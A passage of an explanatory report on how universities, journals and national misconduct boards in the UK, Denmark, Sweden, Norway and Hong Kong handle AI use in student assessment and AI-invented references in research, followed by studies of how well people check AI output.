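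Exam halls are not fully secure either. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports a case in New Zealand that one expert called the tip of the iceberg, warning that banning the glasses would not solve the assessment problem. Sydney requires supervisors to be able to restrict smart glasses, rings and earpieces, but supervisors must first spot them, and some students need glasses or hearing aids. Still, a supervisor has a better chance of noticing a device than a marker has of recognising AI use in an essay.

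### Declarations, interviews and admissions in the UK

UK universities have not settled on either approach. In November 2026, the higher education site Wonkhe published *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK*, based on its reading of the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities. It found that the procedures rely increasingly on students' declarations and admissions and on oral examinations (vivas), with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect.

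All three try to get evidence from the student that the text can't provide. A declaration asks students to state whether and how they used AI. This gives the university a second possible charge, since a false declaration is dishonest even if the rule on AI was vague. But to prove the declaration false, the university still has to show that the student used AI, which was the original difficulty. Students may also ignore the form, and Ansari found limited evidence that many do not complete the declarations their universities require.

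In a misconduct viva, staff question a student about submitted work, which tests understanding better than it tests authorship. A student who carefully studied an AI-written essay might do well, while a nervous student who wrote every word might not. Madeleine's case at ACU lasted six months, and a viva held that long after the deadline would partly test memory.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, accepts vivas as one way to test a student's understanding. Its *Complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct* says that the university must prove the allegation. The university should also identify what aroused its suspicion, understand the weaknesses of detection software and weigh the software's results against other evidence. ACU's handling of the paramedic student, who received nothing beyond the detector's report, would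 have fallen well short of these standards.

Admissions save time, but their reliability depends on the conditions under which students make them. An innocent student may confess if that means a small penalty now instead of months of withheld results. The paramedic student at ACU described that kind of pressure to ABC News, saying that people facing the cost of repeating a course "just do what they want", meaning what the university wants. A university could reduce the risk of false admissions by giving students independent advice and time to think before they admit anything, and by not making them wait longer if they contest the case.

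A week after Wonkhe's review, the Office for Students (England's higher education regulator) and Advance HE (a body that supports university teaching) published joint research and guidance on AI. The two organisations lean towards Sydney's approach. Fleming and Harrison-Graves, who work for them, write that effective assessment will often need formats that prevent AI use, such as exams, presentations and practical tests. They cite the University of Bath, where staff must either hold an assessment in a closed, AI-free environment or assume that students will use AI.

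Some students told the researchers they felt pressured to use AI because they saw it as the most reliable way to get a good grade. Many were frustrated that their universities did not seem able to tell AI-generated work from the students' own. A supervised task would give such students a chance to show what they can do. Fleming and Harrison-Graves add that every assessment should be accessible and inclusive.

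The regulator's message was firmer in press reports. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reported that the regulator expects secure assessments, which in many cases will mean testing without AI. EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) reported that universities could face sanctions if they fail to meet the regulator's requirements on reliable assessment. Fleming and Harrison-Graves, by contrast, say that heavy-handed intervention could constrain innovation and that institutions are best placed to decide what works for them.

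Students' unions may apply pressure sooner than the regulator. Wonkhe's *OfS has handed SUs a rulebook for challenging how universities handle AI* (2026) identifies paragraphs of the guidance that unions can cite against their own universities. A written standard is useful to a student facing an accusation, but it does not ensure that staff follow it. The UK's Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education argues in *The perfect storm* that the main risks to academic integrity lie in the gap between what universities have put in place and what staff and students experience. At ACU, too, the written guidance on the detector was sound but did not match what staff and students experienced.

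### Testing detection against redesign

In a study published in November 2026, Ansari compared detection with redesigned assessment by reviewing documents, not by running an experiment. Ansari coded whether 55 policy documents and 41 research and sector sources supported four propositions. One was that redesigning assessments is more sustainable than detecting or banning AI. Another was that universities should test unaided ability directly, under controlled conditions.

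Of the 55 policy documents, 32 took no position on AI detectors. Sixteen rejected them, five allowed them only as an indicator, one required them, and one relied on locking down students' devices. Only four of the 55 prohibited AI by default.

These counts show what institutions have written but don't measure how well the policies work. A language model proposed the codes and Ansari alone reviewed them. The sample is weighted towards the UK, nine of the documents come from King's College London, and about ten are publishers' policies for authors. Ansari also acknowledges that the sample may over-represent people and institutions that publish on redesigning assessment, who presumably favour redesign. A direct test would assign similar courses to detection or to supervised tasks, then compare false accusations, staff hours and what students could do unaided a year later.

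Ansari concludes that the sources support redesign over detection, but only if the new assessments also provide evidence that students can do the work. Some changes make chatbots harder to use only for a while. For example, a chatbot can't easily answer an essay question about last week's seminar until a student uploads the recording. A supervised conversation about the seminar gives better evidence because the student has to answer in front of the examiner.

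The study also shows that many institutions disagree with Sydney about unsupervised work. Ansari found named categories of AI use in 31 of the 55 documents, often as graded scales like the traffic lights that Sydney rejects. Sydney is right that lecturers can't enforce such categories when students work at home. But students who want to comply still need to know what is expected, and in the study of 20 Australian universities, an explicit instruction in the assignment settled otherwise unclear cases. A lecturer could use a scale as advice on how to learn and rely on supervised tasks as evidence for the degree. That would be close to Sydney's menu, except that students might mistake the advice for a rule and get lower marks than classmates who ignored it.

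## Invented references in research: rulings in Denmark, Sweden and Hong Kong

Students who submit references that AI invented face their university's rules on assessed work, while researchers who do so may face a national board. These boards apply laws that predate ChatGPT and must decide whether an author who didn't check a chatbot's output committed misconduct or was merely careless.

Research misconduct usually means one of three things. Fabrication is making up data or other research material and presenting it as real. Falsification is manipulating material, or changing or omitting data, so that the research misleads. Plagiarism is using other people's text, ideas or results without crediting them. An invented reference comes closest to fabrication, though lawyers disagree about whether a reference counts as data.

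In the Nordic countries, the researcher must also have acted intentionally or with gross negligence, which means taking far less care than a researcher in that position should. Ordinary carelessness, such as mistyping a year, is not enough.

| | What counts as misconduct | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, unless it was of minor importance to the research | Intent or gross negligence |
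| Norway | Fabrication, falsification, plagiarism or another serious breach of research ethics | Intent or gross negligence |
| Sweden | Fabrication, falsification or plagiarism that departs seriously from good research practice | Intent or gross negligence |

*The legal definitions of research misconduct in three Nordic countries.*

Universities deal with less serious cases themselves. In Denmark, each university has a practice committee that can criticise a researcher for "questionable research practice", a milder verdict than misconduct.

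### Ten invented passages in a Danish manuscript

Hans Bonde, a sports historian, was a professor at the University of Copenhagen until January 2025. He submitted a journal manuscript whose introduction contained ten passages that AI had invented, along with the references supporting them. One of the cited authors was John Doe, the English placeholder name for an unknown person. The journal's editor noticed the problem, and Bonde withdrew the manuscript.

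The Danish Board on Research Misconduct found Bonde guilty of misconduct on 9 May 2025, its first such finding in a case involving AI. The decision was anonymised, but his name became public in August 2026, when the newspaper Kristeligt Dagblad obtained the ruling, according to B.T.'s *Professor brugte fiktive kilder lavet af kunstig intelligens* (2026).

Bonde admits a mistake but denies misconduct. He told the board he had been under personal pressure and stress. He wrote to Kristeligt Dagblad that he had never used AI in research before, and that the "absurd" inventions could not have done any harm because anyone could see they were fiction.

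Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed's annual report, *Årsberetning 2025* (2026), explains the board's reasoning. Danish law defines fabrication as the "undisclosed construction of data or substitution with fictitious data" (translation from University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?*). The board first had to decide whether invented references fit this definition. It read "data" broadly and concluded that they do. Bonde had not disclosed the inventions or his use of AI.

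The board found Bonde at least grossly negligent, taking into account the number of inventions and his long experience as a researcher. It gave no weight to his stress, as is its general practice, and called the risk of AI inventing answers a known problem.

Finally, the board asked whether the fabrication mattered to the research. It decided that ten invented references in an introduction were not "entirely peripheral", because an introduction influences how a study is designed. The decision was unanimous. Bonde had retired shortly before the decision, and the university would not say whether it had any consequences for him.

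### The attempt to reopen the case

In November 2025, the board refused Bonde's first request to reopen the case because he had presented no new information. He has since tried again, as University Post's *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling* reported. The new request relies on a 36-page legal opinion by Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, a Copenhagen law professor, who considers the decision invalid.

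Nielsen argues that data means the object of the research, such as measurements or historical sources, and not background literature. Thomas Riis, another law professor at Copenhagen and a former chair of the university's practice committee, disagrees. He points out that the documents prepared for the law call for a broad reading that includes every undisclosed construction. If so, the board was probably entitled to treat the references as data.

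Bonde's lawyer, Jonas Christoffersen, also objects that the board gave no weight to his client's condition, which a doctor and a psychologist had documented. The objection has some merit, because negligence depends partly on what one can expect of a person in a given situation. But many researchers who cut corners are under pressure, and a board that routinely accepted stress as an excuse could hold few of them responsible.

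Christoffersen's best argument is that the invented literature can hardly have influenced the design of the research, because the manuscript was an English version of an article that Bonde had already published in Danish. The board had taken the introduction seriously because of this possible influence. The invented literature could still have misled readers about earlier work if the journal had published the manuscript.

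The request also compares the ruling with a December 2025 decision on a doctoral thesis. The board found 38 instances of plagiarism in that thesis but no misconduct, mainly because they were in a background chapter rather than the author's own analysis. Christoffersen thinks plagiarism is the worse offence, but it may harm readers less than invented references do, because a copied passage can still be accurate.

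Bonde's point that the inventions were obvious works against him on the question of fault. If anyone could see they were fiction, he would have seen it too by reading his own introduction. His argument would also make a researcher's guilt depend on how convincing the chatbot's inventions were. If the board refuses to reopen the case, he can take it to court.

### A book and an expert opinion in Sweden

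Sweden has had a National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct since January 2020, according to the University of Borås's *Research misconduct investigation*. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use in recent book* reported in September 2026 that the board had dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University.

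Dignum's book *The AI Paradox* allegedly contained hallucinated references and other signs of AI use. Dignum denied that any references were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes". The case ended without a finding of misconduct. Dignum is the book's author, so the board did not have to consider the responsibility of co-authors or supervisors.

A faulty reference does not show that the writer used AI, since people also mix up titles and authors when they edit a long list. Under Swedish law, even an invented reference counts as misconduct only if the writer acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

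The Swedish board can also reject a case because the text is not research, as it did with a Lund University professor's expert opinion on an applicant for a post at Uppsala University. Eight of the ten articles the review attributed to the applicant did not exist, according to Flamman's *Regeringens utredare lät AI-tjänst fabricera utlåtande*. The applicant says the professor explained that she had generated the review to see how bad an AI assessment could be, then attached it by mistake.

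In what appears to be the same case, Universitetsläraren's *Expert opinion was partly AI-generated* (2026) quotes an unnamed professor who regretted the error but said they had "carefully read and assessed" the applicant's material. The professor sent a revised report, then resigned from the assignment and gave up the fee. Lund did not open an investigation. The professor's head of department told Flamman that the review was an appendix and had played no part in the assessment.

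Denmark's board applies a similar limit. In February 2025 it declined to examine a researcher's written statement for a court case because the statement was not a scientific product. Such limits keep research boards out of disputes about everything academics write. But an expert opinion can affect whether an applicant gets a job, so a false one may do more direct harm than a false reference in a paper's introduction. If the university also declines to investigate, the applicant has no obvious place to complain.

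### Who answers for a co-author's references

Three months before the Bonde decision, the Danish board ruled on a grant application with eight references that AI had invented. The application had 20 partners, and an outside consultancy had written the introduction, where the references appeared. The accused researchers had not contributed to the introduction, but they had reviewed the whole application, as their own guidelines required.

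The board found that the references were fabricated but that the researchers had not been grossly negligent, so nobody was guilty of misconduct. The application contained almost as many invented references as Bonde's manuscript. This outcome is fair to the researchers but leaves a gap, which a university could close by requiring consultants to confirm that they have opened every source they cite.

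Norway's national committee on research misconduct considered co-authors in more detail in March 2026. A doctoral candidate, her supervisor and a foreign professor had written an article on health and social care, and a librarian could not find several of the works it cited. Further checks brought the total to five invented references in that article and one in another. The university's committee found the candidate and the supervisor guilty of misconduct, and they appealed.

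Granskingsutvalget, the national committee, cleared the supervisor of misconduct in *Om mulig vitenskapelig uredelighet i forbindelse med fiktive referanser (sak 2026/6)* (2026). It considered how much the invented references mattered to the content. The authors had replaced four of them with real works they said they had meant to cite, dropped the other two, and changed only one word of the text. The committee concluded that this was closer to sloppiness than to fabrication. It would have decided differently if the claims had had no basis in real literature or had distorted it.

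An author can pass this test by finding a supporting source after someone has discovered the false one, and for a common claim a suitable source usually exists. The test protects readers from false claims, but it reveals little about whether the author had read anything before making the claim.

The supervisor argued that academics do not check their co-authors' references, and said that the university's vice-rector for research had admitted never doing so. The committee did not accept this as a general excuse. Under the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), each author is accountable for the whole work. A supervisor who is also a co-author must take more care than someone in only one of those roles.

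The committee nevertheless found only "a certain degree" of negligence, because the references looked real and named well-known researchers in the field. In an earlier case, it had found a supervisor who was also a co-author grossly negligent for missing plagiarism. It advised the university to train supervisors in their duties as co-authors, and wanted corrected versions of the two articles to replace the originals.

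The candidate's appeal succeeded too. In Granskingsutvalget's *Om mulig vitenskapelig uredelighet i forbindelse med fiktive referanser (sak 2026/7)* (2026), she blamed disorder, carelessness and a faulty memory, and pointed out that she was still training to be a researcher. The committee again found a breach of good citation practice, but not a serious one.

The University of Hong Kong (HKU) dealt with a similar case, a 2025 demography paper that cited nonexistent works. The first author was a doctoral student. The corresponding author, a senior professor, said the student had used AI to organise the references and had not checked them. HKU ran the investigation itself because Hong Kong has no national board like those in the Nordic countries. By the Norwegian committee's reasoning, the professor would still have been responsible for the reference list, despite the student's role.

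| Case | Alleged or confirmed inventions | Where they appeared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish grant application | 8 references | Introduction, written by a consultancy | Fabrication, but no misconduct |
| Bonde | 10 passages with references | Introduction to an unpublished manuscript | Misconduct |
| Norwegian articles | 6 references | Mostly the introductions to two published articles | Breach of citation practice, but no misconduct |
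| Dignum | Alleged, and denied by the author | Published book | Case dismissed |
| Hong Kong | References to works that do not exist | Published demography paper | University investigation |

*Five cases of real or alleged invented references.*

Bonde received the harshest verdict even though his manuscript, unlike the Norwegian articles, never reached readers. One reason is that AI had also invented the text his references supported. Another is that he had written the manuscript himself, while the Danish researchers had relied on a consultancy.

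Boards can also reach different conclusions about people who wrote a paper together. In a case that did not involve AI, the National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct found four researchers guilty and cleared 16 others (*Decision regarding research misconduct*, 2024). Judging co-authors separately seems better than holding them all equally responsible, since a statistician who ran one analysis could not reasonably be expected to check a historian's footnotes. It only works if co-authors can show who did what, and the Norwegian committee suggested that they record any division of responsibility.

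### Proving that AI was involved

Bonde admitted using AI, but the Norwegian candidate denied it. The university's committee thought AI was clearly the most likely cause of her errors. The national committee decided that nobody had established what caused the errors, and that it did not need to know, because it judged the references by their effect on the articles.

Research misconduct boards can usually avoid deciding whether AI invented a reference. Morten Rosenmeier, a law professor at Copenhagen, told University Post that it does not matter whether a person or a machine wrote false information that a researcher presents as real. A board therefore has little need for an AI detector, whereas universities have relied on detectors to accuse students because the alleged breach was using AI.

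In June 2026, Lanzhou University in China opened an inquiry into a paper with a figure that reportedly carried the watermark of Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. The *Journal of Membrane Science*, which had published the paper in May, began its own investigation. According to Global Times' *Lanzhou University launches investigation into its faculty member's paper* (2026), a complaint alleged that figures might have been fabricated, falsified or manipulated, and questioned whether the authors had disclosed their use of AI as the journal requires.

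A watermark is good evidence that someone used the tool, but it doesn't show that the figure misrepresents anything. An AI-drawn diagram of a membrane might only breach the disclosure rule, while presenting an AI-generated picture as a microscope image would be fabrication. The investigators would have to compare the figure with the laboratory's original data.

### How common invented references are

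Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) give the best estimate of how common invented references are in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet. They examined 2.47 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and held in PubMed Central, an open archive of biomedical research.

The researchers counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no existing publication. According to Particle.news' *Lancet Audit*, they matched titles with the identification numbers in the references, then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They used AI to separate fabrications from formatting problems such as shortened titles. Of 97.1 million references, they flagged 4,046 in 2,810 papers.

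| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 |

*Rates from the audit. The last column is calculated from the middle one.*

The share of papers affected rose about tenfold. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a 12-fold increase in fabricated citations over two years, and other reports give a rise from about 4 to 57 per 10,000. Those figures probably count fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which is higher than the number of affected papers because one paper can contain several. They can't be rates per 10,000 references, since only about 0.4 of every 10,000 references in the audit were fabricated.

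The audit probably misses many false citations. A reference to a real paper that does not support the claim would pass, and a real title with the wrong authors might too. The audit may also wrongly flag a genuine report or an obscure book that is missing from all four databases. These wrong flags should affect the trend in false citations less than the measured level, unless authors have begun to cite such works much more often.

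Topaz and colleagues also mention possible causes other than AI, including deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that produce fake papers for sale. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as language models became more widely used for writing, so AI is a plausible cause of much of the increase. But paper mills can use language models too, so the audit can't show how many of the 2,810 papers came from careless researchers and how many from fraudsters.

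The rate of invented references in published papers is far lower than in the biomedical reference test, where models worked without web search. Most authors must therefore find their references in other ways or remove the false ones before publication. This matters for judging negligence, because it suggests that an author with several invented references has done much worse than most colleagues.

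In May 2026, three editors of a higher education journal published an editorial on academic freedom. At least nine of its 31 references did not exist or gave the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026). The publisher, Taylor & Francis, is investigating.

Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues want journals to check references automatically before peer review. This would also spare reviewers from pasting confidential manuscripts into a chatbot to check the references. According to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, the researchers also want publishers to screen published papers. If one paper in 277 is affected, a journal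 that receives 5,000 manuscripts a year should expect about 18 with invented references, perhaps more since some such manuscripts are never published. That is few enough for staff to ask each author for an explanation.

### Does disclosure help?

Journals commonly require authors to disclose how they used AI. In its recommendations, the ICMJE asks for this at submission and does not allow chatbots to be listed as authors, because they can't take responsibility for the work. Denmark's code of conduct for research, which was updated in January 2026 and is not legally binding, also says authors should disclose AI use in line with recognised guidelines.

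If researchers disclose that a chatbot suggested the literature, an editor can check the reference list before sending the manuscript to reviewers. Disclosure is also a sign of good faith, which may matter if someone later finds an error.

Disclosing AI use does little to make a paper accurate. An invented source is still false if the author acknowledges using ChatGPT, and Riis told University Post that researchers have to check the output as well as disclose the use. Authors who do not check their references may also be the least likely to fill in a disclosure form. Ansari's evidence on student declarations, though limited, supports this.

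A disclosure rule can discourage honesty if editors treat every declared use as suspicious. An author who used AI only to correct grammar would then have a reason not to disclose it. Journals could reduce this problem by checking all manuscripts the same way, whether or not authors declare AI use.

It is unclear whether disclosure would have protected Bonde. Danish law covers only "undisclosed" construction, and the board noted that he had mentioned neither the AI nor the invented references. But readers would not have learned from a general statement about AI use that John Doe's work did not exist. Bonde could have disclosed the fabrication only if he had known about it, in which case he could have deleted it.

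The most useful statements specify what the tool did and who checked the result. University Post ends its article on AI errors with a note that AI helped translate it and an editor reviewed the translation. A researcher could state that a chatbot suggested literature and that a named author opened every source. If a reference turned out not to exist, the journal would know which author was responsible for checking it.

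### Should careless citation count as misconduct?

One argument for treating careless citation as misconduct is that readers rely on references to point to real sources that support the claims, so they don't have to repeat the author's search. Checking whether a source exists usually takes a minute or two, and an author who skips this for a whole list leaves the work to every reader.

Invented references also harm the people they name. Dæhlen (2026) reports in *Slår alarm* that the Danish professor Christian Bjørnskov was astonished to find his name in the reference list of a Norwegian study. A paper in a disability studies journal falsely cited six scholars, including Sarah Richardson, a Harvard historian of science. The journal's editor retracted it and wrote to all six to apologise, which Richardson called "exceptionally thoughtful" in Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). She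 suspects that most such citations are never discovered.

However, a finding of misconduct puts a careless author in the same category as someone who made up a clinical trial. The Norwegian supervisor described the university's contact with the publisher as destructive to the supervisor's career, even though the articles needed only a corrected reference list. Rosenmeier thinks false data in an unimportant section may not amount to misconduct. A correction and a warning would often be enough, and researchers may be quicker to report their own errors if that is all they risk.

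Students do not always get this benefit of the doubt. In Poudyal's comparison, nearly all the Australian universities had rules that prohibited, or might prohibit, submitting AI-invented references. An undergraduate there could therefore be found guilty of misconduct for something that Norway's committee treated as poor citation practice by a doctoral candidate and a professor. The penalties differ, but it is odd to expect less care from academics than from the students they teach to cite.

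Courts have also started to distinguish between student cases. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the Dutch Council of State cleared one student of fraud, even though the thesis contained AI hallucinations, but did not clear two others.

A board could reasonably start by counting the invented references. An author can miss one false entry among 80 despite an honest check, but ten in a single introduction suggest that the author did not check at all. The board could then ask whether the claims are true and whether real sources support them, as the Norwegian committee did. On this approach Bonde was probably grossly negligent, though it is debatable whether errors in an unpublished introduction were important enough for a national board.

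Neither Riis nor Rosenmeier sees a need to add AI to the Danish law. Riis points out that plagiarism has never had a fixed limit on the number of copied words either, and he expects the boundary to emerge from decisions over time. Since the universities' own committees handle the milder cases, he sees a risk that different universities will judge the same unchecked reference list differently.

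## Teaching people to check what AI produces

Universities, journals and research boards expect people to check AI output against something independent of the tool before relying on it. Some universities have started to teach this. Experiments show that people often miss AI errors, but there is very little evidence that a university course helps them catch more.

### San Diego State's first-year course

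San Diego State University requires students to earn a micro-credential in AI during their first year, Local News Matters reported. This is a short online course that ends with a digital badge. In autumn 2025 it built the course into a seminar with more than 4,000 first-year students, according to the university's *First Year Seminar incorporates AI, Adobe Suite tools to drive student success* (2025).

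SDSU's *AAAI Micro-Credential* lists five modules, which take two to four hours in total. They cover how AI works, ethics and responsible use, what AI can do, finding suitable apps, and prompt engineering (wording requests to get better answers), but none is devoted to checking AI output.

*Advancing Generative AI Literacy Through a Faculty-Focused Micro-Credential* (Goldberg, Sobo and colleagues, 2026) describes the assignments in the faculty version, which has the same five topics. Participants take a vocabulary quiz, plan how to handle an ethical problem in their teaching, write a syllabus statement and discuss the pros and cons of different tools. The last module includes some practice in evaluating output, but for its assignment participants submit a chatbot conversation with notes on how they revised their prompts and what changed as a result. Someone could pass all of these assignments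 without finding an error in an AI answer.

The badge for students also depends on activities such as quizzes and writing prompts, according to a university poster by Frazee, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Academic Applications of AI*. The poster recommends good prompts "to help ensure accurate results". Better prompts may reduce errors, but they don't show the user which answers are still wrong.

Making the course compulsory seems to get more students to finish it. By August 2026, 4,348 of the 7,677 SDSU students who had taken part had earned the badge (57%), compared with 470 of 1,710 faculty and staff (27%), for whom it is voluntary. Fewer than 1% of students across the California State system had finished its voluntary courses by April.

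The published results cover only course completion and self-reports. Goldberg and colleagues compared the answers of 135 faculty members before and after the course. Agreement that verifying AI output is necessary rose from 5.33 to 5.49 on a six-point scale, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The question left little room for improvement because more than half of the participants had already given the highest answer before the course.

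Faculty reported using AI more after the course, but their trust in its accuracy did not change. If they kept checking the same share of its output, they would now rely on more unchecked answers than before. SDSU (2026) presents this combination of more use and continued caution as the balance it wanted. It leaves effects on students to future research.

SDSU is unusually well placed to do that research. It could randomly assign half of its 228 or more seminar sections to take the course in September and the other half in November. In October, every student would get the same AI-written page with, say, four planted errors. If the September group found more of them, the course would have taught students something about checking.

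### A medical exercise with a measured result

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) measured what 185 second-year medical students did in a shorter programme. The students received a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a patient case. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again.

Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and did not change for the remaining 94. The students then rated how much AI had influenced them. Those whose accuracy had changed, in either direction, gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy had not. They seem to have noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether their accuracy had improved.

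This is more informative than SDSU's survey, but it still can't show whether the lecture worked, since every student attended and there was no comparison group. Hayden and colleagues recommend adding a discussion with faculty after the case. That seems sensible, because students who never learn that the chatbot misled them have no reason to act differently next time.

Training can change behaviour at least briefly. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop improved how middle-school pupils managed their use of a language model in a science task. The paper argues that researchers should evaluate such courses by what pupils do as well as by what they say about themselves. A workshop for young teenagers may not work the same way for doctoral students, but universities could easily use the same method of evaluation.

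### What checking involves

Suppose a master's student uses a chatbot to help write a thesis on sleep and exam results. The chatbot supplies 40 references, a summary of a long article, an analysis of a dataset and an interpretation of some interviews, each of which needs a different check.

**References.** The student first has to check that each work exists by searching for its title in a library catalogue or database and comparing the authors, year and journal. If two of the 40 references are invented and the student checks only ten at random, there is a 56% chance of missing both (30/40 × 29/39).

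| References checked | Misses both | Finds one | Finds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 20 | 24% | 51% | 24% |
| 30 | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

*Chances of finding two invented references in a list of 40. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.*

Even a student who checks 30 of the 40 references has a 44% chance of missing at least one invented reference, unless finding one prompts the student to check the rest. Checking all 40 takes 80 minutes, at two minutes each. Existence checks should therefore cover every reference, and software can do much of the searching.

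The student also has to open each source and check whether it supports the claim. A thesis might state that short sleep lowers exam marks and cite a real study that found only that tired nurses make more mistakes. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) describes this kind of error as more common and harder to detect than an invented source. Databases can confirm that an article exists, but reliable tools for checking whether it supports the claim are still under development.

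At ten minutes per source, this second check would take almost seven hours for the whole list. A student short of time should start with the claims the argument depends on, then check a random sample of the rest. Sampling is better at catching common problems than rare ones. If ten of the 40 sources failed to support their claims, a random sample of ten would miss all of them only 3.5% of the time. Finding one would be good reason to check the others.

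To check an AI-generated summary of an article, a student can trace each statement back to a passage in the article. This finds false statements but not omissions, so the student also has to skim the article for important points the summary left out, such as a warning that an effect disappeared in the larger of two samples.

Even careful researchers may check what an AI accepts but not what it rejects. Walker, Fesler and colleagues used a language model to screen papers for a Stanford review of AI in education, published in November 2026. Researchers then read the 97 papers that passed and kept 32. They acknowledge that the model may have rejected relevant studies before anyone saw them. Reading a random sample of the rejected papers would have given some idea of how many.

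*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) distinguishes two common errors in AI data analysis. In one, the code produces the right result but the chatbot describes it wrongly. In the other, the code leaves out a step, such as a filter, so the result is wrong.

Suppose the student's dataset contains 100 people, of whom 20 missed the exam and are recorded as zero. The other 80 averaged 65. If the code includes the absentees, it gives an average of 52, and rerunning it won't reveal the error. The student could catch it by checking how many people were included in the average, or by working out the answer by hand for five people, including one absentee. If the code had correctly produced 65 but the chatbot had described it as the pass rate, the student could catch the mistake by comparing the description with the code's output.

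A student can't look up whether a chatbot has interpreted a set of interviews correctly, for example when it concludes that the interviewees blame their phones for poor sleep. The student can read some of the interviews and note the themes before seeing the chatbot's version, then look for passages that contradict it. A second reader who has seen neither version can also note the themes independently. These checks can expose a weak interpretation, but they can't prove that an interpretation is right, because two readers may disagree and both have a reasonable case.

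Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is not an independent check on its answer. As *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) points out, students can't tell whether a model that changes its answer has corrected an error or is just agreeing with them. Asking a different model is somewhat better, but both models may have learned the same mistake.

The students in that study mostly reported invented citations and false facts. This probably reflects which errors are easy to find rather than which are most common. They seemed to spot obvious errors in familiar subjects and miss subtle ones in subjects they did not know.

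### How many planted errors people catch

Experimenters can measure how well people check AI output by planting errors in it and counting how many people catch. Even experts miss many of them. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts review AI ratings of teaching videos after some of the ratings were deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four.

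The experts also had their own ratings, which they could revise. They did so about equally often whether the AI was right (17% of ratings) or wrong (21%). Forming their own judgement first may have protected them from some of the planted errors, but they also made little use of the AI's correct ratings.

In *Is That Clear?* (2026), researchers planted errors in a language model's answers and showed some participants a clarifying question from the model before it answered. These participants said they had noticed the error in 40% of the faulty answers, compared with 50% without the question. The difference was not statistically significant, so the question may have had no effect, but there is no sign that it helped people notice errors.

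When the model had asked a question, participants reported 37% of the errors unrelated to the question but only 23% of the errors close to it. People may assume that a model that has just asked about their budget will get the budget right. A feature that makes a tool seem careful could therefore draw attention away from the part that most needs checking.

Participants agreed with the faulty paragraph 24% of the time if they said they had noticed the problem and 92% of the time if they had not. This suggests training should concentrate on finding errors, since most people who find one will reject it without being told to.

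People check more when they have a reason to. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* describes three experiments in which 1,372 participants solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others.

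In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher with AI than without it when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. On these figures, the assistant would raise average accuracy if it was right more than 37.5% of the time. This helps explain why people keep using a flawed tool with little checking. The average is less reassuring for a university, because the harm from one invented reference in a thesis can outweigh the benefit of several good ones.

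In the third experiment, with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether their answer was right. The share of faulty advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Wharton Executive Education (2026) calls this a more optimistic finding, but people still followed most of the faulty advice. The same people received both the bonus and the feedback, so it is unclear which helped. Instant feedback is also rare at universities, where a student may not learn that a source was false until weeks after handing in an essay, if at all.

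Another option is to have people answer before they see the AI's output. In a small experiment summarised by Walker and colleagues, 42 US undergraduates either answered first, verified the AI's output or used it freely. Those who answered first rated the AI as less credible than those who used it freely did. The ratings of the group told to verify did not differ significantly. Credibility ratings do not measure how many errors students catch, but the result gives slightly more support to requiring students to try the task themselves first than to telling them to check the output.

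*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that participants who trusted the chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. A warning that made everyone equally suspicious of every answer would therefore prevent some errors but cause others. Lecturers would do better to tell students which outputs are most likely to be wrong, such as references that a model produced without searching the web.

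Some students are already too suspicious of AI. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study, examined 315 attempts at quiz questions. Students answered wrongly after ignoring a correct AI suggestion in 46 attempts, and after following an incorrect one in only 13. The researchers conclude that students did not over-rely on AI.

That conclusion is too generous, because the number of times students followed bad advice depends on how often they received it. The study lists 13 attempts in which students followed an incorrect suggestion and nine in which they rejected one and got the answer right, so they followed bad advice in 59% of these 22 attempts. The numbers are small, but they don't show that students are good at spotting errors.

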